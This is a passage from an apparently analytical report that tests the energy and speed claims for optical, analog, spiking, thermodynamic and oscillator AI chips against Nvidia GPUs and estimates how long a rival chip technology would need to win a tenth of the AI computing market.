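Other estimates support the same conclusion. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study of transformers on optical hardware that found savings mainly for large models serving many requests together. *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (2026) reports that converters use most of the power in many electronic analog designs, which can use more energy per operation than digital chips. It reports better prospects for optical chips because they can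 do so many operations at once.

### What if multiplication were free?

Suppose multiplication takes 40% of a system's energy and a new chip reduces that to nothing. The other 60% remains, so the whole system improves by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-0.4}=1.67\ \text{times}.$$

If conversion then adds back a tenth of the original energy, the gain falls to 1/0.7, or 1.43 times. A tenfold gain would require multiplication to have used at least 90% of the original energy. The same arithmetic applies to time. If multiplication had taken no time in BERT, a layer would have run only 2.6 times faster.

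Tomich and colleagues simulated a GPU and an optical chip jointly processing prompts for two language models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. The optical chip cut energy use by at most half, and only for the longest prompts. It did not make the work faster, and the fastest arrangement often left the matrix multiplications on the GPU. With a 400-token prompt, the optical multiplications took 49% of the combined system's energy for Llama-7B, so even optics that used no energy would have reduced the total by only another factor of 1.9. For GPT-2 with a 200-token prompt, the share was 21% and the possible further reduction was a factor of 1.3. The simulation left out noise, drift and calibration, so the real savings would probably be smaller.

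Resistor grids can escape part of this limit because they also save the energy of reading weights, which is the larger use of energy when a chatbot writes its answer. This works only if the whole model fits in the resistors. In a 2023 IBM experiment, five chips held 45 million weights, or about 9 million each. At that density, a model with 70 billion parameters would need nearly 8,000 chips. When a transformer compares tokens with one another, it also multiplies numbers that depend on the user's text. Those numbers change too often for resistors that are slow to rewrite, so another circuit has to store and process them.

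### What Lightmatter and Microsoft built

The most impressive optical demonstration so far is the processor Lightmatter described in *Nature* in April 2025. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) reports that the processor ran the image network ResNet, the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games, without retraining them for the hardware. It performs 65.5 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format, using 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light. The package contains a million optical components, but also 50 billion transistors to control them and handle the signals, compared with 80 billion transistors in an H100.

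These figures come to about 0.8 trillion operations per joule. An H100 manages about 1.4 trillion at 16 bits, counting the energy its memory uses, and is about 15 times as fast. Mario Chemnitz, a photonics researcher at the University of Jena, gives a more favourable comparison in heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently*. He calculates that the processor is about as fast as an H100 and three times as fast as Nvidia's older A100, with ten times the A100's energy efficiency. His speed comparisons are correct if he used the Nvidia chips' ordinary 32-bit rates, but AI developers rarely use those because the chips' matrix units are many times faster at lower precision.

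Accuracy also varied by task. According to heise online, the processor reached 90% of a conventional chip's accuracy when classifying images but just under 30% when answering questions in natural language. José Capmany Francoy, an optical communications professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, thought the results on transformers were not yet fully competitive. That is a serious weakness because most AI companies now run transformers.

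Microsoft's machine avoids converters for most of the calculation. It multiplies with light, does the remaining steps with analog electronics, and feeds the result straight back in as the next input. The signal circulates until it stops changing, and each round takes about 20 nanoseconds. Repeating the calculation this way also limits noise. For example, if each round replaced x by 0.5x + 1, the value would settle at 2, and a disturbance of 0.1 would shrink to 0.05 after one round and 0.025 after two.

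The prototype has only 256 weights, at 9-bit precision. It classified MNIST digits with about 95% accuracy, and reached about 98% when it ran 16 such networks in turn, totaling 4,096 weights. An ordinary computer first condensed each image with a digital layer of 12,544 weights, 49 times as many as the optical part could hold. The signal settled in 180 nanoseconds, but the researchers measured it for 6.4 microseconds to reduce noise, which made each answer about 35 times slower.

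Kalinin and colleagues project that a larger version of their prototype could perform 500 trillion operations per joule, against 4.5 trillion for a GPU, which is the source of the claim that the machine is a hundred times as efficient. Nobody has built this larger version, which would draw 800 watts and have 100 million weights, about 390,000 times as many as the prototype. The researchers also assume that every weight does useful work two billion times a second. The machine needs networks that settle to a stable answer, and standard transformers don't. The researchers reply that looped language models with billions of parameters already exist and reason well, so developers might adopt suitable models for reasons unrelated to this hardware.

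### IBM's resistor grids and Q.ANT's Fourier transforms

IBM's work is the best evidence for electronic analog chips, because it has run larger networks. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio et al., 2023) describes a 45-million-weight speech network, spread across five chips, that came close to the accuracy of the digital version. Each chip could sustain up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule but lacked the digital circuits needed for the other steps in the network.

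A second IBM design put those circuits on the chip. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory for deep neural network inference* (Le Gallo et al., 2023) reports about 2.5 trillion operations per joule in the chip's more precise mode and 9.8 trillion in a faster, less precise one. An H100 performs about 2.8 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. The IBM chip was made with a manufacturing process several generations older, so a modern version should do better. Even so, the advantage left after adding the converters looks far smaller than the hundredfold gains developers sometimes project.

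The newest results come from the German company Q.ANT, which on 17 November 2026 introduced the NPU Gen 2+, an optical processor that works beside a GPU or CPU. According to Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*, the processor ran a language model together with an AMD GPU, using light to compute a Fourier transform in place of an attention layer. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a combination of waves, which an arrangement of optical parts can do in a single pass.

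Replacing attention with a Fourier transform changes the model. Attention compares every token with every other, which takes a million comparisons for 1,000 tokens, whereas a Fourier transform mixes them in a fixed pattern. A digital chip can transform 1,000 numbers in roughly 10,000 steps. In 2021 Google researchers found that FNet, a small language model that uses this kind of mixing, kept 92–97% of BERT's accuracy on a standard language test and trained 80% faster on GPUs. Since the change saves work even without optics, a fair test of Q.ANT's processor would compare it with a GPU running the same modified model and count the energy needed to convert the data. The announcement gives no model size, precision or measured energy use, and describes the energy savings only as potential.

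| System | Largest AI task shown | Precision | Trillion operations per joule | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter, 2025 | ResNet, BERT and Atari games | 16-bit format with shared exponents | 0.8 | Processor package with converters, apparently without outside memory |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Small images, 4,096 weights | 9-bit weights | 500 | Projection for a machine not yet built |
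| IBM speech chip, 2023 | Speech, 45 million weights | Analog weights | Up to 12.4 | Chip only, without some digital steps |
| IBM 64-core chip, 2023 | Small colour images | 8-bit inputs and outputs | 2.5–9.8 | Multiplication, with converters |
| Q.ANT Gen 2+, 2026 | One type of layer in a language model | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Nvidia H100, for comparison | Large language models | 8-bit | 2.8 | Whole accelerator at peak speed, with memory |

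### How developers answer the precision problem

The best reply is that AI needs less precision than it used to. Digital chips have moved from 32-bit numbers to 4-bit ones, and Lightmatter points out that lower precision especially helps optical chips, because their energy use rises exponentially with precision. Going from 8 bits to 4 cuts the number of photons needed by a factor of 256, while the energy of a digital multiplier falls only about fourfold, since it grows roughly with the square of the number of bits.

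But the result of a multiplication needs more bits than its inputs. Adding 128 products of 4-bit numbers can produce a 15-bit result, and an 8-bit converter would keep only the top half. Neural networks often tolerate this loss of precision. Lightmatter reduces it with a shared exponent for each block of numbers, much like the scale factors in Nvidia's 4-bit format, so that small values still use the converter's whole range. *The Bright Side of AI* explains that the chip rescales the numbers in each block before the optical step and reverses the scaling afterwards.

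Training can also make a model more tolerant of errors. In IBM's *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel and colleagues (2025) retrained language models of up to 3.8 billion parameters with simulated analog noise. The models performed about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs. McMahon cites a simulation of a network with 60 optical layers in which accumulated noise did no noticeable harm, but cautions that experiments need to confirm such results. Precision therefore looks like a manageable problem for inference, though models would need some retraining and calibration for each kind of chip.

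### Why training is harder

Training needs more precision because it adds up very small corrections. If an 8-bit weight ranges from −1 to 1, its neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, so rounding would erase a correction of 0.0001 every time. Digital training programs solve this by keeping a more precise copy of each weight. An analog chip could rely on a digital copy too, but storing, updating and transferring that copy is much of the work the analog chip was meant to avoid.

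Training also changes every weight after each batch of examples. McMahon notes that devices that store weights where they do the multiplication are often slow to update them. Slow updates are fine for a finished model, which uses the same weights billions of times, but they are a problem even for some work that resembles inference, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and then adjusts its weights according to how good the answers were.

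Optical developers have shown that fast weight updates are possible. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate for inference* describes a chip that can change its weights 60 billion times a second and was trained on the hardware itself to classify small images. It uses only two light modulators and passes the numbers through them in a rapid stream. But memory and converters must supply a new weight for each multiplication, and the chip's total speed is about 8,000 times lower than an H100's at 16 bits.

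Most developers therefore train digitally and use the new hardware only for inference. Microsoft trained its networks on a digital simulation of its machine, then transferred the weights. The machine gave the same label as the simulation for 99.8% of test images. This approach could still save a lot of energy if inference dominates AI computing, but optical and analog chips could not replace the digital clusters used for training.

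### What can customers buy?

Q.ANT is the company closest to selling optical processors for data centres. In November 2025 it began taking orders for servers with its second-generation chip, with deliveries due in the first half of 2026 (Q.ANT, 2025). Two German research centres, the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, already run its hardware (The Quantum Insider, *Q.ANT Expands Photonic AI Computing Through IONOS Partnership*, 2026). The cloud company IONOS is the first commercial customer. In November 2026 the two companies began a pilot that gives selected users access to an optical processor in a German data centre (Elektronikpraxis, *Q.ANT und Ionos starten Pilotprogramm für photonisches Rechnen*, 2026). The pilot aims to find out which AI applications benefit, so Q.ANT does not yet have a settled market. Systems that combine the second-generation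 chip with the Gen 2+ are due in the second half of 2027.

Q.ANT makes its chips from thin-film lithium niobate on a pilot line in Stuttgart. The combination of a special material and a small factory hurt gallium arsenide. Lightmatter's processor is better placed because it was made with standard silicon manufacturing, but the company has postponed optical computing. It now sells optical links between chips, which leave the arithmetic to GPUs. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* schedules a full optical computing system for "2030+". The decision by a leading developer of optical processors to sell links first is fairly strong evidence that light is more useful today for moving data than for computing.

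Forecasts for the technology are more hopeful. GESDA's *Optical Computing*, an outlook from a Geneva foundation that tracks emerging science, envisions optical processors becoming a mainstream AI technology within five years and a general-purpose one within 25. The five-year forecast would require much faster progress than the companies' own schedules suggest. It would be much more credible with a favorable independent measurement of the energy a complete optical server uses per token when running a large language model at normal accuracy.

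## Could brain-inspired and probabilistic chips replace digital ones?

Brain-inspired and probabilistic chips are further from replacing digital ones than optical and analog chips are, because most of them save energy only on models that developers do not use. Spiking chips, which are brain-inspired, save energy when most of their artificial neurons are inactive, and probabilistic chips save energy on work that consists of drawing random samples. Models suited to either kind still perform well below the best transformers.

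### How a spiking neuron works

In an ordinary neural network, every neuron passes on a number at every step, even if the number is tiny. A spiking neuron instead keeps a running total, called its potential. Incoming pulses add to the potential, which leaks away between pulses. When the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron sends out its own pulse and the potential resets to zero.

Suppose a neuron's threshold is 10 and its potential halves at each time step. Pulses of 6, 4 and 7 arrive in three successive steps. The potential is 6, then 3 + 4 = 7, then 3.5 + 7 = 10.5, so the neuron fires. If the same pulses arrived four steps apart, the potential would peak at about 7.3 and the neuron would not fire, so the timing of the pulses carries information.

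Most spiking chips implement these neurons with digital circuits, but a single device can also act as a neuron. Scientific American describes an IBM device in which electrical pulses slowly crystallise a glassy material until its conductance jumps, and the device fires within nanoseconds.

A spiking chip is event-driven, meaning it works only when a pulse arrives. Each neuron that receives the pulse reads one weight and adds it to its potential. A neuron that sends no pulse triggers none of this work, but the chip still uses some power because its transistors leak and it has to keep the potentials up to date.

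### When does silence save energy?

Let $a$ be the share of connections that carry a pulse in one time step, $c$ the energy of handling one pulse on one connection, relative to one multiplication on a dense digital chip, and $T$ the number of time steps per answer. Ignoring idle power, spiking saves energy when

$$a\times c\times T<1.$$

If an event uses ten times as much energy as a dense multiplication and the network needs one time step, a spiking chip saves energy only when fewer than 10% of connections are active. In a layer with a million connections, 5% activity means 50,000 events, which use as much energy as 500,000 multiplications, or half the dense total. At 20% activity, the spiking chip uses twice the dense total. Many spiking networks also need several time steps to reach an answer. With four steps, the limit falls to 2.5% per step.

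An event takes more energy because its location isn't known in advance, so the chip has to send an address with each pulse and fetch weights from scattered places. A TPU's grid, by contrast, reuses every number it fetches. A GPU also shares each read of the weights among hundreds of users, which reduces the energy per multiplication and so raises $c$. Spiking chips therefore compare best on work for a single user or sensor, such as processing video from a camera whose view rarely changes.

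Digital chips can skip work too. Many large language models divide their weights into blocks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or about 5.5%. The blocks are large enough for a GPU to multiply efficiently, so to skip more work than a GPU, a spiking chip would have to find further computation to skip within that 5.5%.

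### What have brain-inspired chips run?

| System | Task | Baseline | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's Hala Point, 2024 | Artificial network fed with random noise | None | 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule |
| Intel's Loihi 2, 2025 | Writing text with a 370-million-parameter model | Transformers on a small Nvidia GPU for robots and other devices | Up to 3 times the speed, half the energy |
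| SpiNNaker2, 2023 | Language modelling with a small event-based network | LSTM, a type of network older than the transformer | Equal accuracy |
| IBM's NorthPole, 2023 | Classifying images | Nvidia's V100 GPU from 2017 | 25 times as many images per joule |

Hala Point, which Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and has 1.15 billion artificial neurons. Intel's figure of 15 trillion operations per joule is about five times an H100's 2.8 trillion, but it appears to include operations the machine skipped. Intel's test network had only a tenth of the usual connections, and only about a tenth of its neurons were active. If so, the machine actually performed about 0.15 trillion operations per joule. Each would then have used about 19 times as much energy as an operation on an H100, so the tenfold figure in the example above is not pessimistic.

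The Loihi 2 language model is more relevant because it generated text and was compared with a real baseline. Its developers call the results preliminary. The model also restricts most weights to −1, 0 or 1, so part of the gain may come from its design rather than the chip. SpiNNaker2, from the Dresden University of Technology and the University of Manchester, has 152 small conventional processors that exchange events. Its developers reported that it used less energy than conventional hardware when handling one request at a time, which is the easiest case for an event-driven chip.

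NorthPole has the best results of the four, but it is an ordinary digital chip that does not use spikes, so it belongs to the incumbent platform. It is brain-inspired mainly in placing memory beside the computing circuits. In 2024 IBM ran a 3-billion-parameter language model on 16 NorthPole cards and produced each token in under a millisecond. IBM reported that this was 47 times as fast as the most energy-efficient GPU it tested and 73 times as energy-efficient as the fastest GPU. These are separate comparisons, so NorthPole may not have beaten any one GPU by both amounts. Each chip holds only 224 megabytes, so it has the same difficulty with large models as Groq's design.

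In 2025, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released the SpikingBrain models, the largest prominent spiking language models. They converted existing Qwen models and trained them further on hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. The larger model has 76 billion parameters and uses about 12 billion of them per token. About 31% of the signals were active, so even with one time step the models would save energy only on a chip where each event uses less than about 3.2 times the energy of a dense multiplication. The researchers also reported a more than hundredfold speedup in starting to answer a prompt of 4 million tokens. That speedup comes mainly from a form of attention that needs less computation and also works on ordinary GPUs, so it is not evidence for spiking hardware.

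### Where does the 478-fold speedup come from?

Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) reports a more recent result that looks far more impressive, a speedup of up to 478 times over Nvidia's A100. The chip reconstructs the folded surface of a brain from a scan. It is closer to the analog chips of the previous section than to a spiking chip, and the comparison with the brain is about its response time.

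The task requires solving equations that gradually deform a surface into the right shape. A solver works in steps and keeps adjusting their size, because large steps cause errors and small ones waste time. The new chip stores the step size in a phase-change memory cell. It ingeniously adjusts the step size using drift in the cell's conductance, which is normally a flaw in analog memory.

The abstract of *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026) gives a range of 50 to 478 times. Maier (2026), in *Turning a Flaw into Feature*, lists the run times behind it. The GPU took between 1.8 and 21 seconds, depending on the permitted error, and the chip between 3.8 and 426 milliseconds. Dividing the times gives

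$$\frac{1.8\ \text{s}}{0.0038\ \text{s}}\approx474,\qquad \frac{21\ \text{s}}{0.426\ \text{s}}\approx49.$$

The 478-fold speedup is therefore for the loosest error tolerance. At the tightest tolerance, which is a million times stricter, the speedup is about 50-fold. The times behind these figures also combine measurements of the chip with simulations of the rest of the system.

Even 50-fold is a large gain, but the task suits a GPU badly. Its matrices are at most 128 numbers wide and its steps must run one after another, so most of an A100 would be idle. The new chip was 3.8 to 36 times as fast as dedicated chips for the same kind of problem. Both ends of the range for the A100 comparison are about 13 times these figures. If the two ranges cover the same runs, existing dedicated chips are already about 13 times as fast as the A100, and only the rest of the speedup comes from the new design.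 A language model has much wider matrices and no step size to adjust, so the result implies very little about running one.

### Computing with noise

Thermodynamic chips are probabilistic chips that get their randomness from heat. Heat makes the electrons in any circuit move at random, and digital chips use energy to keep this noise from changing a 0 into a 1. A thermodynamic chip uses the noise to draw random samples, which some AI models need in large numbers.

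The start-up Extropic builds its chips from probabilistic bits, or p-bits, which flip at random between −1 and +1. Each p-bit's neighbours influence its odds. If $h$ is the sum of the neighbours' values, each multiplied by the strength of its connection, plus any bias of the p-bit's own, the chance of +1 is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2h}}.$$

A p-bit with no bias might have two neighbours, with connections of 0.3 and 0.2. If both neighbours are +1, $h$ is 0.5 and the p-bit is +1 about 73% of the time. If both are −1, the chance falls to 27%. After many updates, the p-bits' values together form a random sample from a distribution that the connections define. Training adjusts the connections until the likely samples resemble, for example, images. A digital chip can do the same, but it has to calculate each probability and generate a random number to compare with it.

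According to Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026), the company's Z1 chip has about 269,000 p-bits, each connected to 16 neighbours, and uses less than one watt. The company has finished the design and plans early access for customers in 2027. Z1 uses standard transistors, and Extropic (2026) says older factories with spare capacity can make its chips. This is an advantage over rivals that need new materials. The US government has also signed a non-binding letter of intent for up to $75 million.

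Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) estimates that a small transformer-like model would use 0.29 microjoules per token on Z1 chips paired with a reprogrammable digital chip. An H100 running at 10% of its peak speed would use 41 microjoules, or 139 times as much. At peak speed, the H100 would use about 4 microjoules, or 14 times as much as the Z1 system.

Both ratios leave out the model's last layer, which scores every possible next token. Including it raises the Z1 system's energy to about 136 microjoules. On Extropic's assumptions, an H100 at 10% of peak would need about 130 microjoules for the complete model, so the saving disappears. A GPU could run the last layer instead, but that layer holds about 26 million weights and the rest of the model only 11.6 million, so even if Z1 used no energy, the total would fall by just 31%. The last layer is a much smaller share of a large model, so this problem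 should shrink with size. But the estimate also leaves out the energy of moving data between the two kinds of chip, and nobody has measured the whole system.

Another start-up, Normal Computing, uses noise for linear algebra. A noisy voltage fluctuates less when the circuit pulls it back more strongly. If the pull has strength 4, the voltage's variance is proportional to 1/4, so measuring the variance amounts to dividing by 4. With many connected voltages, the pulls form a matrix, and the measured variances and correlations give its inverse. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023), on the company's early eight-dimensional prototype, found that a GPU was faster on small problems. It predicted that the thermodynamic method would overtake an Nvidia RTX A6000 at about 3,000 dimensions and be ten times as fast at 10,000.

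Normal has since made a chip, CN101, for models that generate images and video. *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), from ARIA, the British agency that funds the work, reports that the chip passed its first test in August 2025. Normal is aiming for a thousandfold gain in energy efficiency, but ARIA says it is still unclear how far the approach can scale.

Theoretical estimates of the energy savings are far higher. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) calculates that such a machine could recognise a handwritten digit using about 4×10⁻¹⁶ joules, over ten million times less than a digital chip. Converting a single output to digital form would use more than 7,000 times as much energy as recognising the digit, if it took the 3.17 picojoules that Tomich and colleagues assumed for optical chips. As with analog multiplication, most of the energy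 would go to reading out the answers.

The best measurements so far come from optimisation. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) reports that its machine reached a target solution 17 to 25 times as fast as a GPU and used 3.6 to 5.1 times less energy. The times exclude each run's fixed costs. This is good evidence that p-bits can be useful at scale, but the test used the kind of problem that suits them best, and the energy saving is much smaller than the estimates for unbuilt machines.

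### Unconventional AI's oscillators

Unconventional AI has raised $475 million to develop hardware it has not yet built, according to The Next Web. Its founder, Naveen Rao, previously led AI at the software company Databricks. The Component Club's *Are Analog ICs the Way Forward in AI?* (2025) reports that the company hopes to make its first large analog chip with TSMC within five years, or by about 2030.

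Its latest evidence is an image generator, Un-0. Unconventional AI's *Introducing Un-0* (2026) explains that the model consists mainly of oscillators, which behave like metronomes on a shared table. Each pulls the others towards or away from its own rhythm:

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=\omega_i+\sum_j K_{ij}\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i).$$

Here $\theta_i$ is an oscillator's position in its cycle, $\omega_i$ is its natural speed, and $K_{ij}$ is how strongly oscillator $j$ pulls on it. Training sets the speeds and strengths. The oscillators start at random positions, a smaller group steers them towards the requested type of image, and a decoder turns their final positions into pixels.

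Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* reports scores for how far the generated images differ statistically from real ones, with lower scores being better. On small images, 64 pixels wide, the score improved from 8.41 with 6,656 oscillators to 6.74 with 16,384, about as good as well-known generators when they first appeared. The company accepts that today's conventional generators are better and need fewer parameters.

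Un-0 is a respectable result for an unusual model, but it ran as a simulation on ordinary chips, so it provides no evidence of energy savings. Unconventional AI's thousandfold figure is a goal. Wiring is also likely to be a problem. Un-0 can connect any oscillator to any other, and its 16,384 oscillators form about 134 million pairs. Extropic's Z1 has 2.1 million connections because each p-bit connects to only 16 others. If Unconventional AI has to limit its wiring in the same way, it will need to show that a sparsely connected Un-0 still makes good images.

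### Did the algorithms lag because the hardware was scarce?

All these chips gain most from algorithms that are not yet competitive at the frontier of AI. Spiking chips need networks whose neurons are mostly silent. In Extropic's transformer-like model, each output depends on only four inputs, compared with 512 in an ordinary layer of the same width. A customer who accepts a weaker model to save energy may have to make it larger or train it longer to compensate, which offsets some of the saving.

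Developers reply that the algorithms lag because hardware to run them was scarce. Extropic's *thermodynamic computing from zero to one* argues that researchers designed today's algorithms for GPUs because GPUs were already popular, which is Hooker's hardware lottery. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) gives an example. Many image generators alternate between a large neural network's prediction and a simple random step, but the mathematics doesn't require this division of labour. If random sampling took little time and energy, a more elaborate random step might take over part of the network's job.

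The reply is plausible for thermodynamic chips, which are only a few years old. It is weaker for spiking chips, because IBM introduced TrueNorth in 2014 and Intel introduced its first Loihi in 2017. Researchers can also simulate spiking networks on GPUs, and although these simulations are slow, they should have revealed a clearly more accurate algorithm by now. Spiking networks might still do better at larger sizes, since conventional neural networks also looked mediocre until researchers could train large ones.

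The fair test for rival architectures, with models of several sizes, would also decide this question if researchers measured the energy each complete system uses per answer at equal quality. The most important result would be how the energy saving changes with model size. Extropic estimates that its model needs about ten times as many training operations as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to reach the same quality, but that each operation on Z1 uses about a thousandth of the energy. It concludes that a hundredfold saving remains. Suppose the ratio of operations, now ten, doubled with every tenfold increase in model size. GPT-2's smallest version has 85 million parameters by Extropic's count, so at 850 billion the ratio would be 160 and the saving only about sixfold. If the ratio stayed at ten, the saving would be a hundredfold at any size.

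Extropic has begun to collect this evidence, but its largest training runs used about 2×10¹⁸ operations. It extrapolates that matching the smallest version of GPT-2 would take nearly 50 times as many. Researchers can test quality on GPUs now, and Extropic already uses AI agents to search for better designs. Testing energy use will require working Z1 systems.

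## How long would a rival technology take to reach useful scale?

A rival technology that exists only as a prototype today would probably need at least ten years to supply a tenth of new AI computing. Engineers first have to turn the prototype into something a factory can make reliably. Sales of the new device then have to grow faster than a market that is growing 2.5-fold a year. AI has begun to speed up chip design, but much of the delay comes from factories, experiments and cautious customers.

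### From laboratory device to product

| Step | What has to happen | What takes most of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Test chip | Many copies of the device work together on one chip | Making and measuring samples |
| Design tools | Software predicts how the devices behave, so engineers can plan large circuits | Measuring devices, then programming |
| Factory qualification | The factory makes the chip repeatedly with few defects, and samples survive heat and ageing tests | Production runs and tests |
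| Packaging | Engineers connect the chip to memory, power and cooling | Design, then physical tests |
| Software | Existing models run well on the chip | Programming |
| Customer trials | Buyers run real work on a few machines | Waiting for results and for the next budget |
| Volume | Factories and suppliers add capacity | Building and equipping them |

The steps overlap, and a fault found late can send a team back to an early step. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), which describes an AI system that designs chips, notes that a mistake may force a "re-spin", which requires new masks (the stencils for printing the circuit) and another production run. A run on an advanced process takes roughly three months, not counting packaging and testing. If a new device needs six rounds of five months each, its developers will wait two and a half years, even if they can redesign it overnight.

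### A TPU, a wafer-sized chip and a new kind of light

Google's first TPU shows how quick the process can be. In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would have to double its data centres. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google then designed, verified, built and deployed the chip in 15 months.

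Google's team managed this by avoiding almost everything new. The TPU used the same 28-nanometre manufacturing process as Nvidia's K80 GPU and plugged into Google's existing servers. The server sent it instructions, so the team didn't have to design circuits to fetch them. To save time, the team left out support for skipping zeros. The software worked with TensorFlow, which Google's developers already used, and Google was the only customer. A decade after the first deployment, TPUs made up about a fifth of the AI computing capacity sold worldwide, though they may have passed a tenth much earlier, when the market was far smaller.

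Cerebras, an American start-up, makes a chip that takes up a whole silicon wafer and is 58 times as large as a leading GPU. According to the company's stock market prospectus (Cerebras, 2026), its founders had the idea in 2015, when nobody knew how to power such a chip without melting the circuit board or package it without cracking it. The first wafer-scale processor appeared in 2019, according to Converge Digest, and customers received the first systems in 2020.

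Large sales took several more years. The founders say the market was not ready, although the difficulty of leaving CUDA probably also played a part. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to deploy 750 megawatts of Cerebras hardware in a deal worth more than $20 billion. Cerebras's revenue was $510 million in 2025, according to Renaissance Capital (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) reports $211 million for the third quarter of 2026, up 55% in a year. Broadcom's quarterly revenue from AI chips is about 80 times as large and more than tripled over a year, so Cerebras is falling further behind despite its growth. Cerebras also makes ordinary digital chips at TSMC, while an optical or analog start-up has to solve similar problems and get a new kind of device to work.

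The slowest case is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns on today's chips using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. It belongs to the incumbent platform, but it shows how long new physics can take to enter a chip factory. Hofman (2022), in *Making EUV*, a history for the Dutch manufacturer ASML, gives the main dates:

- In the mid-1980s, Hiroo Kinoshita projected the first EUV images in Japan.
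- In 1997, ASML began its EUV programme.
- In 2006, ASML delivered prototypes to two research centres, one of which made the first full-size test chips in 2008.
- In 2010, Samsung received the first pre-production machine.
- In 2019, the first commercial product with EUV-made chips went on sale.

Jos Benschop, who started the programme, had once predicted volume production in 2006. One cause of the delay was the light source. It has to hit 50,000 droplets of tin a second, twice each, and took years to become bright enough for a factory to make chips fast enough to be economical. Once chipmakers had a machine, they also needed time to adapt their masks, light-sensitive coatings and design software, and a change to one affected the others.

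EUV took a long time to develop despite ample money and willing customers. ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years, and its largest customers contributed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes the eventual success partly to government laboratories, industry partnerships and large amounts of patient private capital. Investors in a rival paradigm would need similar patience, with less assurance that the whole industry wants the result.

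Development seems to take longer when more of the manufacturing is new. Three successful projects are weak evidence for this, but the pattern also fits the earlier hardware contests. Leaving out failures makes the typical wait look shorter than it is.

Customers can be slow to adopt much smaller changes too. Epoch AI found that new number formats took three to four years to come into wide use, even though they did not require a new kind of computer.

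### How long does it take to win a tenth of the market?

Suppose a rival technology supplies 0.01% of the AI computing capacity shipped in a year. To reach 10%, its share must grow 1,000-fold. If its shipments grow fivefold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold, its share doubles every year. Ten doublings multiply the share by 1,024, so reaching 10% takes about ten years. If its shipments instead grow tenfold a year, its share quadruples every year and it takes about five years.

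In general, if the rival's shipments grow by a factor $r$ each year and the total by a factor $g$, going from share $s_0$ to share $s_1$ takes

$$t=\frac{\ln(s_1/s_0)}{\ln(r/g)}\ \text{years.}$$

| Growth in total shipments | Rival grows 3-fold a year | Rival grows 5-fold | Rival grows 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 38 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| 1.5-fold a year | 10 years | 5.7 years | 3.6 years |
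| None | 6.3 years | 4.3 years | 3 years |

A company that tripled its output every year would be one of the fastest-growing manufacturers in the world, but at the market's present growth rate it would need nearly four decades to reach useful scale. Slightly faster market growth would make the wait longer. Epoch AI estimates that newly installed capacity grew 2.7-fold in 2025, and at that rate the ten-year wait in the first row becomes 11 years.

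Most rivals have not yet reached 0.01% of the market, the starting point for this estimate. If chipmakers ship about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, 0.01% of the market is 3,300. Matching their 16-bit speed would take roughly 50,000 processors like the one Lightmatter demonstrated. Lightmatter plans a full optical computing system for 2030 at the earliest. If it started with 0.01% of the market that year and grew tenfold annually, it would reach 10% in about 2035.

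Sustaining such growth would also be extraordinary. Fivefold annual growth for ten years would multiply output almost ten million times. Total new AI computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, but Epoch AI attributes this to a surge in demand after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Nvidia already had a mature product to sell. An established product can grow quickly when suppliers have prepared for it, as when TPU shipments doubled in a single quarter of 2026. A newcomer might manage tenfold annual growth for a year or two from a tiny base, but five years of it seems unlikely.

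The market can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for ten years either. At that rate, manufacturers would ship about 300 billion H100-equivalents in 2036. If each drew as much power as an H100, they would need about 60 times the electricity the world now generates. Chips 20 times as efficient would still need three times as much as the world generates. Growth will therefore slow, which helps a rival. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year until 2030 and 1.5-fold a year afterwards, a rival that starts with 0.01% of it in 2026 and grows fivefold a year throughout would reach a tenth of it after about 7.4 years instead of ten.

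But the rival may not keep its pace if the market slows. When AI companies run short of money, they have less to spend on experiments with unfamiliar hardware. A slowdown caused by scarce electricity or memory would hurt the rival less, because buyers would still want more computing.

When a rival reaches a tenth of new shipments, it still has slightly less than a tenth of all the computing in use. If its shipments grow fivefold a year while total shipments grow 2.5-fold, it has about 7.5% of all the computing sold so far when it reaches 10% of shipments. It needs another five months to reach 10% of all the computing sold.

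### Has AI shortened chip design?

The best-known example is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, which runs finished models. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it and Broadcom had taken the chip from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. A leading-edge chip usually takes two to three years from concept to tape-out, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. OpenAI says AI helped its engineers explore possible circuits and shortened the cycles of designing, measuring and checking. All About Circuits reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the time its models saved "very surprising to us".

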